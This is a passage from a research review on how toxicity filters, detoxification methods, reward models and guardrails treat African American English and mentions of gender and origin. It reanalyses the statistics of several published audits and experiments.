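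Human ratings showed no clear gap between AAE and white-aligned prompts. Raters judged an average of 11% of the original model's continuations toxic after AAE prompts and 10% after white-aligned prompts, compared with 2% and 4% for the filtered model. These rates are for single continuations, so they should be much lower than the automatic rates, which count a prompt as toxic if any of its 25 continuations is. With 100 samples per setting, the standard errors were two to four points, so the study could have missed a moderate gap. Still, the result suggests that Perspective's sensitivity to dialect explains at least part of the gap in the automatic rates.

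The raters received no information about dialect or race. Welbl and colleagues defend this by arguing that a language model has no identity, so it can't safely use reclaimed slurs even if members of a group can. They accept that this would be the wrong approach for some applications.

Park and Rudzicz (2022), in *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, reduced toxicity for every group they tested. They trained one copy of GPT-2 further on clean text and another on toxic text, then lowered the clean model's probabilities for tokens that were likely under the toxic model. The share of toxic continuations fell from 5.83% to zero for prompts about African Americans and to 2.91% for prompts about European Americans. These percentages are consistent with six toxic texts out of 103 for each group before detoxification, falling to zero for the first group and three for the second. Toxicity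 rates also don't measure whether the model still writes well about a group.

### Correcting for gender and toxicity together

UDDIA, the method whose theorem assumes independent attributes, aims to avoid such side effects by correcting for bias and toxicity at the same time. Yang and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 Large with 175 prompts containing a gendered word. They paired each prompt with a copy that swapped the gendered word, such as "woman" for "man".

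| Method | Corrects for | Toxicity probability | Toxicity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Nothing | 71.4% | 20.6 |
| UDDIA, debiasing only | Gender | 40.0% | 30.9 |
| UDDIA, detoxifying only | Toxicity | 28.3% | 24.6 |
| DExperts | Toxicity | 19.7% | 20.0 |
| UDDIA, unified | Gender and toxicity | 10.0% | 15.4 |

The unified version, which combines debiasing and detoxifying, had the lowest toxicity and the smallest gap between groups. Debiasing alone nearly halved toxicity but widened the gap by ten points, and detoxifying alone also widened it, so correcting for one attribute can affect the other in more than one way. Yang and colleagues take the unified result as evidence that debiasing feedback makes detoxification work more evenly across groups.

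The gap measure makes this conclusion less certain. It averages the absolute difference in toxicity within each pair of prompts. Under the usual definition of toxicity probability, a prompt either counts as toxic or doesn't, so the gap is the percentage of pairs in which only one version does. With an average toxicity of 10%, that percentage cannot exceed 20. Some of the fall from 20.6 to 15.4 may therefore be a by-product of lower toxicity overall. The measure also doesn't show whether the male or the female prompts were more often toxic.

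### UDDIA on AAE and standard English

For race, Yang and colleagues used 2,019 AAE tweets and their standard English equivalents as prompts. They report the toxicity probability for each dialect, so readers can calculate the gap in other ways. The odds ratio in the table compares the odds of toxicity, where a rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1.

| Method | AAE | Standard English | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio | Paper's gap measure |
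|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 83.9% | 73.5% | 10.4 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 23.3 |
| DAPT | 48.9% | 40.8% | 8.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 32.2 |
| DExperts | 29.8% | 18.2% | 11.6 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 28.2 |
| UDDIA, detoxifying only | 33.1% | 21.1% | 12.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 31.8 |
| UDDIA, unified | 23.9% | 10.2% | 13.7 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 23.0 |

The unified method produced toxic text far less often for prompts in both dialects, but the reduction was larger for standard English than for AAE. The difference between the dialects grew from 10.4 to 13.7 points, and the ratio of the AAE rate to the standard English rate rose from 1.1 to 2.3.

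The paper's own measure barely changed, from 23.3 to 23.0, because it counts pairs in which only one prompt led to toxic text, regardless of which one. Combining it with the rates for each dialect gives the split. In the original model, only the AAE prompt led to toxic text in about 17% of pairs, and only the standard English prompt did in about 6%. After the correction, these figures were about 18% and 5%, so the AAE prompt was the one that led to toxic text in a larger share of the unequal pairs.

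The disparity shrank by one measure. A standard English prompt was originally 1.6 times as likely as an AAE prompt to produce only harmless text, and this ratio fell to 1.2. But the odds ratio, which avoids the choice between counting toxic and harmless prompts, rose from 1.9 to 2.8. The mutual information between the prompt's dialect and toxicity also roughly doubled, from 0.012 to 0.025 bits. The 3.3-point rise in the plain difference is only about twice its standard error, so it would be weak evidence on its own.

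DExperts and the detoxifying version of UDDIA left the odds ratio at 1.9, and DAPT lowered it. It rose only in the version of UDDIA that adds a race loss to the toxicity loss, a step that relies on the independence assumption. This pattern would be expected if adding the losses did harm.

### Other explanations for the wider gap

This doesn't prove that the independence assumption caused the wider gap. Yang and colleagues never ran UDDIA with the conditional term that their appendix proposes, so the term's effect on the gap is unknown.

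A more ordinary explanation is that UDDIA's race classifier, which relies on names, places and racial terms, doesn't recognise AAE. In a separate test on prompts that name a race, such as "The black person had a job as", the debiasing version reduced the difference in average toxicity scores between races from 13.7 to 2.7 on simple prompts and from 9.9 to 6.5 on more varied ones. These tests used a smaller GPT-2 and no detoxification, but they suggest that the race loss works better when race is expressed in ways the classifier was built to detect.

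The toxicity scorer is another possible cause. Perspective gives harmless AAE higher toxicity scores, and a model that receives an AAE prompt may continue in AAE. Once the correction has removed most of the real insults, these false alarms could make up a larger share of the text still flagged as toxic. Welbl and colleagues' human ratings fit this explanation. Yang and colleagues had people rate the debiasing and detoxifying versions separately, but they report no human ratings of the unified version by dialect.

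A direct test would run UDDIA with and without the conditional term, using a race classifier that recognises dialect. Raters who know AAE would have to judge the output, because a change in the gap could otherwise come from the scorer.

### Fluent output and poor prediction

Yang and colleagues report that UDDIA's text is more fluent than the original model's, as measured by its perplexity under another version of GPT-2. For AAE prompts, the detoxifying version lowered perplexity from 60 to 28, while the unified version lowered it only to 47.

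Xu and colleagues measured how well the corrected model itself predicts text written by people, whereas Yang and colleagues measured how well GPT-2 predicts the corrected model's continuations. A model that answered every AAE prompt in standard English could do well on Yang and colleagues' measure, because GPT-2 predicts standard English better, but badly on Xu and colleagues'. Lower perplexity after AAE prompts might therefore mean better writing or less AAE. Comparing the dialect of the continuations with that of the prompts would show which.

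When Yang and colleagues tested prediction on Wikipedia text, UDDIA's perplexity was 1,580, compared with 22.8 for the original model. DExperts did even worse, at 45,707. Yang and colleagues explain that the extra models and classifiers were trained on a narrow set of comments, which shifts the generator away from its original training text. Part of UDDIA's fluency safeguard works by regenerating whole sentences, so it doesn't operate in this test. Even so, the result suggests that corrections during generation can damage a model's ability to predict ordinary text, including text unrelated to race or toxicity.

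### Balanced and imbalanced training data

In controllable text generation, a user specifies several attributes at once, such as a positive, non-toxic text about sport. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared nine methods for this in *Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation with Disentangled Counterfactual Augmentation*, using balanced and imbalanced training data. In the imbalanced version, 70% of the news texts on each topic were negative and 30% positive. Their own method, MAGIC, uses GPT-2 medium.

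MAGIC splits its representation of a text into a topic part and a sentiment part. It then combines the topic part of one text with the sentiment part of another to imitate combinations that are rare in the data. For each training example, it also draws one with the opposite sentiment. When generating, it creates further representations that match the combination the user wants.

The table shows the average score for sentiment, topic and non-toxicity, where higher is better.

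| Method | Imbalanced data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 70.7 | 71.0 |
| GeDi | 82.3 | 81.4 |
| PriorControl, the best earlier method | 86.2 | 92.2 |
| MAGIC | 92.6 | 92.9 |

Imbalanced data lowered PriorControl's score by six points and barely changed MAGIC's. Without the step during generation, MAGIC's score on imbalanced data fell to 86.9, so that step accounts for much of its advantage. Removing the artificial combinations from training lowered the score to 90.5. Liu and colleagues also tested ChatGPT, which scored 92.5 without either technique but followed topics less accurately than MAGIC.

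All four topics have the same 70 to 30 split, so topic and sentiment are independent, although Liu and colleagues call the imbalance a correlation between attributes. The experiment therefore tests the effect of scarce combinations rather than of correlated attributes. It is still relevant to race and toxicity, because harmless AAE is scarce in toxicity corpora. MAGIC's results suggest that developers can compensate for such a shortage, at least when a classifier can label the second attribute reliably. The classifiers that would label dialect and toxicity, however, share the corpora's biases.

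Imbalance also had little effect on non-toxicity. Only topic and sentiment were skewed in the news texts, and nearly every method scored above 90% for non-toxicity on both versions of the data.

### Steering several attributes in newer models

GPT-2 is now old, and Yang and colleagues found that UDDIA's debiasing had less effect on larger versions of it. Researchers working with newer models often use steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal representations as it generates text. They usually calculate the vector from examples with and without an attribute. Controlling several attributes then means adding several vectors, which may interfere with each other.

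Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, steer Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for truthfulness, toxicity and bias together. Their method, MAT-Steer, changes a representation h to

h + G₁(h)θ₁ + G₂(h)θ₂ + G₃(h)θ₃.

Each θ is the vector for one attribute, and each G is a gate between 0 and 1 that controls how much of that vector a token receives. A word like "the" should receive almost nothing. Training pushes the gates towards 0. It also penalises vectors that point in similar or opposite directions, so that one correction is less likely to cancel another.

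MAT-Steer outperformed fine-tuning and earlier steering methods on question sets for all three attributes, with an average accuracy gain of about 3%. This is good evidence that developers can reduce toxicity and bias together in models from 2024. But an average score for each attribute can hide a gap in toxicity between dialects, as UDDIA's results show.

Keeping the vectors at right angles also doesn't make the attributes independent. Nguyen and colleagues use a separate dataset for each attribute and sum the losses. If the toxic examples contained more AAE than the harmless ones, the toxicity vector could point away from AAE even if it were at right angles to the bias vector. The penalty would prevent the two vectors from conflicting, but it wouldn't correct for correlations in the data used to learn either one.

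*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that simply adding separate vectors works reliably if each is applied at the right layer and strength. The researchers tested four models on output language, conciseness and a "jailbreak" attribute (getting around a model's safeguards). A text's language has no obvious link to its conciseness, so the result may not extend to attributes as closely linked as dialect and toxicity.

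Steering can also make a model use more AAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested six open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of them preferred the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". The researchers calculated the average difference between the models' representations of AAE and standard English versions of 7,000 tweets. Adding this vector at four layers made the models match the user's dialect more often. The improvement was about twice that of the best alternative, with little loss of fluency in standard English.

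The study measured dialect preference, fluency and sentiment but not toxicity. If the AAE tweets in the pairs contained more swearing on average than their translations, the dialect vector might also increase swearing. A developer could check this by measuring toxicity before and after steering, preferably with human raters.

A model that uses more AAE doesn't necessarily use it well. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, compared text from three language models with interviews and tweets by speakers of the dialect, and found that the models' AAE repeated stereotypes about African Americans. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, designed a test closer to ordinary use. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini write the next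 turn in 100 excerpts from real conversations, and assessed how often the models used AAE features and how well the replies fit.

Safety training in newer models may not have the same effect as older detoxification methods. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared the standard Llama 3.1 8B with an uncensored version on AAE prompts. The uncensored version was only 1% less accurate, but its text scored 11% higher for reading ease. The standard models already gave simpler explanations to AAE users, so the researchers suggest that safeguards may restrain this tendency. However, the uncensored model might write more simply for everyone, and reading ease is a different outcome from toxicity or the ability to continue a text in AAE. The result is still a reason not to assume that the damage found in GPT-2 carries over to current models.

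## Audits of data filters, guardrails and reward models

Most of the experiments so far used GPT-2 or classifiers that researchers had trained for the purpose. Audits examine components that developers use in practice. Filters choose the web pages a model learns from, reward models shape its answers later in training, and guardrails then check what users write and what the model replies.

An audit can show that a working component treats groups differently, but not that an independence assumption is the reason. None of the components below adds up separate losses for race and toxicity as UDDIA does, and most have no term for race. A filter that deletes every page containing a certain swear word will delete a larger share of pages in dialects where that word is more common, whatever the filter's developers believed about race and toxicity.

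### The C4 blocklist

C4, the collection of web pages that Welbl and colleagues filtered further, had already been through several filters, including one that deletes every page containing any word on a blocklist. The list, which includes "sex" and "n\*gga", began as a way to keep certain words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021). Dodge et al. compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist and found that the blocklist disproportionately removed text in AAE and text about LGBTQ+ identities.

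*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) reports counts with and without the blocklist. The Blodgett model identifies 447,032 of 395 million pages as AAE without the blocklist, and 280,604 of 365 million with it. The blocklist therefore removed 37% of the AAE pages and about 8% of the others. The mutual information between dialect and removal is only about 0.0006 bits because AAE is rare, as it is in the Founta corpus.

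The Blodgett model was built for tweets, and it does poorly on web pages. Three AAE speakers read 1,054 of the texts it identified as AAE. They found features of AAE in 45% of those with scores between 50% and 60%, and in only 23% of those above 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or names of artists, such as Lil Wayne. As with tweets, a single swear word can make a page count as AAE, and the same word can get the page deleted.

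The 37% may therefore be too high, but the disparity is probably real. The annotators recognised AAE more often among the removed pages than among those that remained. The blocklist also reduced the frequency of all 17 AAE grammatical constructions that a separate tool detects. The most common construction before filtering, leaving out "is" or "are" as in "he running", became much rarer.

The blocklist also did some of what its developers intended. The annotators judged more of the removed AAE texts than of those that remained to be inappropriate for a language model to write, although they rarely agreed on which ones. They also thought that 51% of the texts with AAE features that remained in C4 were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-written, and others were companies imitating AAE on social media. Restoring the deleted pages would give a model more AAE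 to learn from, but much of it might not come from native speakers either.

### Sixteen newer filters

To filter data, developers now rely more on trained classifiers than on word lists. Deas and colleagues tested 16 such classifiers on pages from RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered web collection, comparing pages that score at least 80% for AAE with an equal number that score at least 80% for white-aligned English. Thirteen classifiers gave the AAE pages lower average scores, which makes those classifiers more likely to delete AAE.

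Only one of the 16 filters is a toxicity classifier. Most of the others judge quality, often by how closely a page resembles a trusted source. Correcting the toxicity labels would not change these filters, so a developer could remove the correlation between dialect and toxicity labels and still train a model on very little AAE. The three exceptions are surprising because two of them use Wikipedia as their example of good writing.

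The test compares average scores and doesn't count how many pages each filter would delete at the cut-off a developer would use. The AAE pages were also about a third shorter than the others and may have covered different subjects, and either difference could affect a judgement of quality.

In a second test, eleven of the filters were more likely to keep transcripts of AAE conversations than AAE tweets or hip hop lyrics. The transcripts contain AAE grammar but few of the spellings and expressions typical of the tweets and lyrics, so the filters seem to respond to more than grammar. Such transcripts are rare online, and Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may affect the amount of AAE in a corpus more than filtering does.

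### Filters that remove more mentions of men

The results were less uniform in an audit of mentions of people. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on web pages that name people with entries in Wikidata, a public database, and grouped the people by gender and origin. "Post-colonial" covers people from former colonies and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that six of the filters removed.

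| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase terms | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, above 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

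The blocklist removed mentions of women nearly twice as often as mentions of men, but it removed fewer mentions of post-colonial people than of Western people. Perspective treated all four groups almost equally. This is compatible with the evidence that Perspective overrates the toxicity of AAE, because these sentences are about well-known people and needn't be in any particular dialect.

Some of the gap between men and women comes from pornography, which the blocklist is meant to remove. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among Western women whose mentions the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed, but it wasn't among the five most common before filtering.

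The two quality filters removed far more text than the others, and they removed more mentions of men. They were poor substitutes for toxicity filters. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of the sentences that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged, so flagged sentences made up a larger share of the remaining text.

These results may not apply to the filters used for the best-known models. Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers increasingly describe their filters in general terms or not at all.

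### Reward models

After training a language model on filtered text, developers collect prompts with two answers each and record which answer people prefer. They train a reward model to predict these choices, then use its scores to train the language model further.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, took 1,843 prompts from a standard benchmark, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and translated the prompts and answers into African American English (AAE) with fixed rules for grammar and spelling. They then tested 17 reward models on both the original and translated versions. A reward model is correct when it scores the preferred answer higher. This method keeps the content the same in both dialects, which the filter audits could not do.

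All 17 models were less accurate in AAE. Their accuracy fell by 1 to 7 percentage points, with an average of 4, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly preferred a refusal for the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred the answer that gave the number for "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The models also scored the AAE version of an answer 0.4 to 1.0 standard deviations lower than the standard English version. This did not hold for text written by people. On 2,365 pairs of AAE texts and standard English versions, mostly tweets, six models scored standard English significantly higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no clear difference.

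Mire and colleagues put less weight on the human-written pairs, because tweets are unlike the answers reward models usually score and the pairs had no prompts. The translations also have a weakness, because AAE speakers had rated text from the spelling rules at only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The reward models may therefore have penalised odd text as well as AAE. A useful control would make the same number of spelling and grammar changes without imitating any dialect.

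When the prompt was in AAE, all 17 models gave a higher score to an answer in standard English than to the same answer in AAE. Training on these scores would discourage a language model from matching the user's dialect. Whether that is a harm depends on what users want. In one study that Mire and colleagues cite, AAE speakers trusted a chatbot less when it used AAE. The loss of accuracy is harder to defend because it means worse judgements about which answer is helpful or safe.

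These results do not isolate toxicity. A reward model gives one score for everything people like or dislike in an answer, so a low score for AAE could mean that the model treats it as offensive or just that it was trained on little of it. Mire and colleagues found little AAE in the preference data and consider this a partial explanation for the low scores.

### Guardrails

A guardrail is a separate model that labels a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues ran three guardrails and four training-data filters on the same web sentences. The sentences mention people's gender or region of origin, so the audit doesn't test dialect and tests race only indirectly. The table shows the share of sentences flagged and omits one filter that flagged almost nothing.

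| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase terms | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

All three guardrails flagged sentences mentioning transgender people more often than those mentioning cisgender people, and sentences mentioning women more often than those mentioning men. But the Hatebase terms flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones, and the Dolma classifier flagged the two at similar rates. Llama Guard and MD-Judge flagged mentions of non-binary people no more often than mentions of men.

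The rates are high because the researchers calculated them on sentences that at least one filter had flagged. On 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, the guardrails marked only about 1.5% to 4% as unsafe. But the published rates don't fully match this description. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates for each group would add up to at least 100%. For cisgender mentions they add up to only 77%, so at least 23% of those sentences must have passed all four filters, which would make the cisgender group look safer.

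The selection matters because the transgender mentions contained blocklisted words much more often, and most of those words are sexual. Suppose Llama Guard flagged only sentences with a blocklisted word, and flagged the same share of them in both groups. It would have to flag 44% of these sentences to reach 21.5% of all cisgender mentions, and the same rate would flag 34% of all transgender mentions. Blocklisted words could therefore account for up to 12.5 points of the 16.6-point gap. By the same calculation, they could account for the whole gap in the other two guardrails.

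The gap could still be harmful. A blocklist that disproportionately removes discussion of LGBTQ+ identities may treat ordinary words about a group as obscene, and a guardrail that learned the same association would make the same mistake. To find out whether this happened, the researchers would have to compare the groups separately among sentences with and without blocklisted words.

They also had two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decide whether they would remove each one from training data. The students would have kept 91.3% of what guardrails flagged and 88.5% of what filters flagged. This suggests that the systems flag a lot of acceptable text, but the figures are not error rates for the whole web, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Guardrails are also built to judge prompts and answers, and text that is useful in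 training data could still be a poor chatbot answer.

### Five moderation systems in eleven languages

In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues compared a word list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models. All three authors have ties to Tuteliq AB, which develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online, and they argue for the company's approach. They didn't test any Tuteliq product, and the test sentences are public.

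One set contains harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as those that quote a hateful remark to object to it. The other contains hateful sentences with no slurs or swear words. For each language, the first figure below is the share of harmless sentences flagged, and the second is the share of hateful sentences missed.

| System | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|
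| Word list | 53% / 61% | 4% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% / 42% | 44% / 52% | 58% / 19% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41% / 15% | 43% / 50% | 23% / 72% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26% / 9% | 29% / 63% | 20% / 77% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 61% / 1% | 69% / 16% | 57% / 40% |

The word list has no false positives in Hindi because its Hindi entries are in a different script from the text and match nothing. Looking only at false positives would hide the abuse it misses, as it would for Halevy and colleagues' ensemble for AAE.

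The larger guard models are much better than the small one at separating the two sets in nine of the languages, but barely better in Arabic and Hindi. Improving a system's average performance can therefore widen the gap between groups. But the false positive rates of the two larger guard models varied between languages by no more than chance would produce, so not every moderation system over-flags unequally.

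The comparison includes no dialects of English, so its relevance to AAE is indirect. The English sentences do include reclaimed slurs, and the small guard model flagged 52% of them. The guard models' error rates on real social media posts could be quite different, because the test sentences follow templates and the models were built to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy.

### Current chat models

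*LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, from July 2026, tests how much dialect still affects models after this training. The researchers had Gemini translate 17,479 AAE tweets into standard English and back into AAE, then asked six open-weight models whether each version was positive, negative or neutral. To exclude translation errors, they kept only the tweets whose original and back-translated AAE versions got the same label from a given model. Depending on the model, 13% to 48% of these tweets got a different label in standard English.

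The top of that range probably overstates the effect of dialect. The published figures imply that Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-R1 changed their labels for nearly half the tweets between the two AAE versions, and for only slightly more (53% and 51%) between dialects, so these two models are mostly inconsistent. The other four models changed their labels for roughly 3% to 8% of tweets between the AAE versions and for 15% to 22% between dialects, which is much better evidence of sensitivity to dialect.

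The same audit tested whether six models favored AAE or standard English continuations of AAE text. All six predicted standard English more easily. When the researchers prompted the models to choose, however, Gemma-3 picked the AAE continuation 63% of the time. The preference for standard English was strongest with grammatical features such as the double negative in "ain't nobody", so swearing probably isn't the whole cause.

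Older chat models were also less accurate on questions written in AAE. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on social science questions fell from 85.3% to 71.1% when a language model had rewritten them in AAE. Its accuracy on logic puzzles fell from 63.8% to 62.0%. A check found that 93.7% of the rewritten questions kept their meaning, so rewriting errors might explain several points of the drop in social science, but not all of it.

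### The same correlation at several stages

A correlation between dialect and toxicity labels can affect a language model at several stages. If filters remove much of the African American English (AAE) from the training data, the model learns to predict AAE less well, as it did in experiments by Welbl and colleagues. A reward model that scores standard English higher then makes the model less likely to use the AAE it did learn. Finally, a guardrail may flag AAE in a user's input or the model's output. Developers usually build reward models and guardrails from pretrained language models, so these can inherit the gaps that filtering left in the training data.

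Separate audits are not enough to calculate the combined effect. The blocklist reduced AAE's share of C4 to about 68% of what it had been. If two more filters each had the same proportional effect, the share would fall to 46% and then 31% of the original. But if all three filters looked for the same words, the second and third would find nothing left to remove, and the share would stay at 68%. For two filters,

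P(kept by both | AAE) = P(kept by the first | AAE) × P(kept by the second | AAE, kept by the first).

An audit that runs each filter on the same unfiltered text doesn't measure how often a later filter removes text that the earlier ones kept. Multiplying the filters' separate rates assumes that their decisions are independent given the dialect, much as adding the losses for race and toxicity treats those two attributes as independent.

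Filters can also offset each other. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's figures, the blocklist removes more mentions of Western women than of Western men, and the OpenWebText filter does the opposite. If the two filters acted independently, a corpus that went through both would keep 64% of the mentions of Western women and 54% of those of Western men, reversing the blocklist's bias.

The 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues comes closest to testing accumulation, because it runs filters and guardrails on the same sentences. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the C4 blocklist agreed with MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard at about 0.5, and with Llama Guard at 0.25. Some of the text that the blocklist removes before training would therefore also be flagged if a user typed it into a chatbot. But the researchers did not train a model on the filtered text or run a guardrail on its output,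 so the combined effect of filters and guardrails remains unknown.

No published study appears to have measured that effect for AAE as of late 2026. Measuring it would require training the same model with and without a filter, training each version further with and without a reward model, and comparing how all four respond to AAE and standard English before and after a guardrail. Even a small model would be enough to learn whether the disparities multiply, overlap or cancel out.
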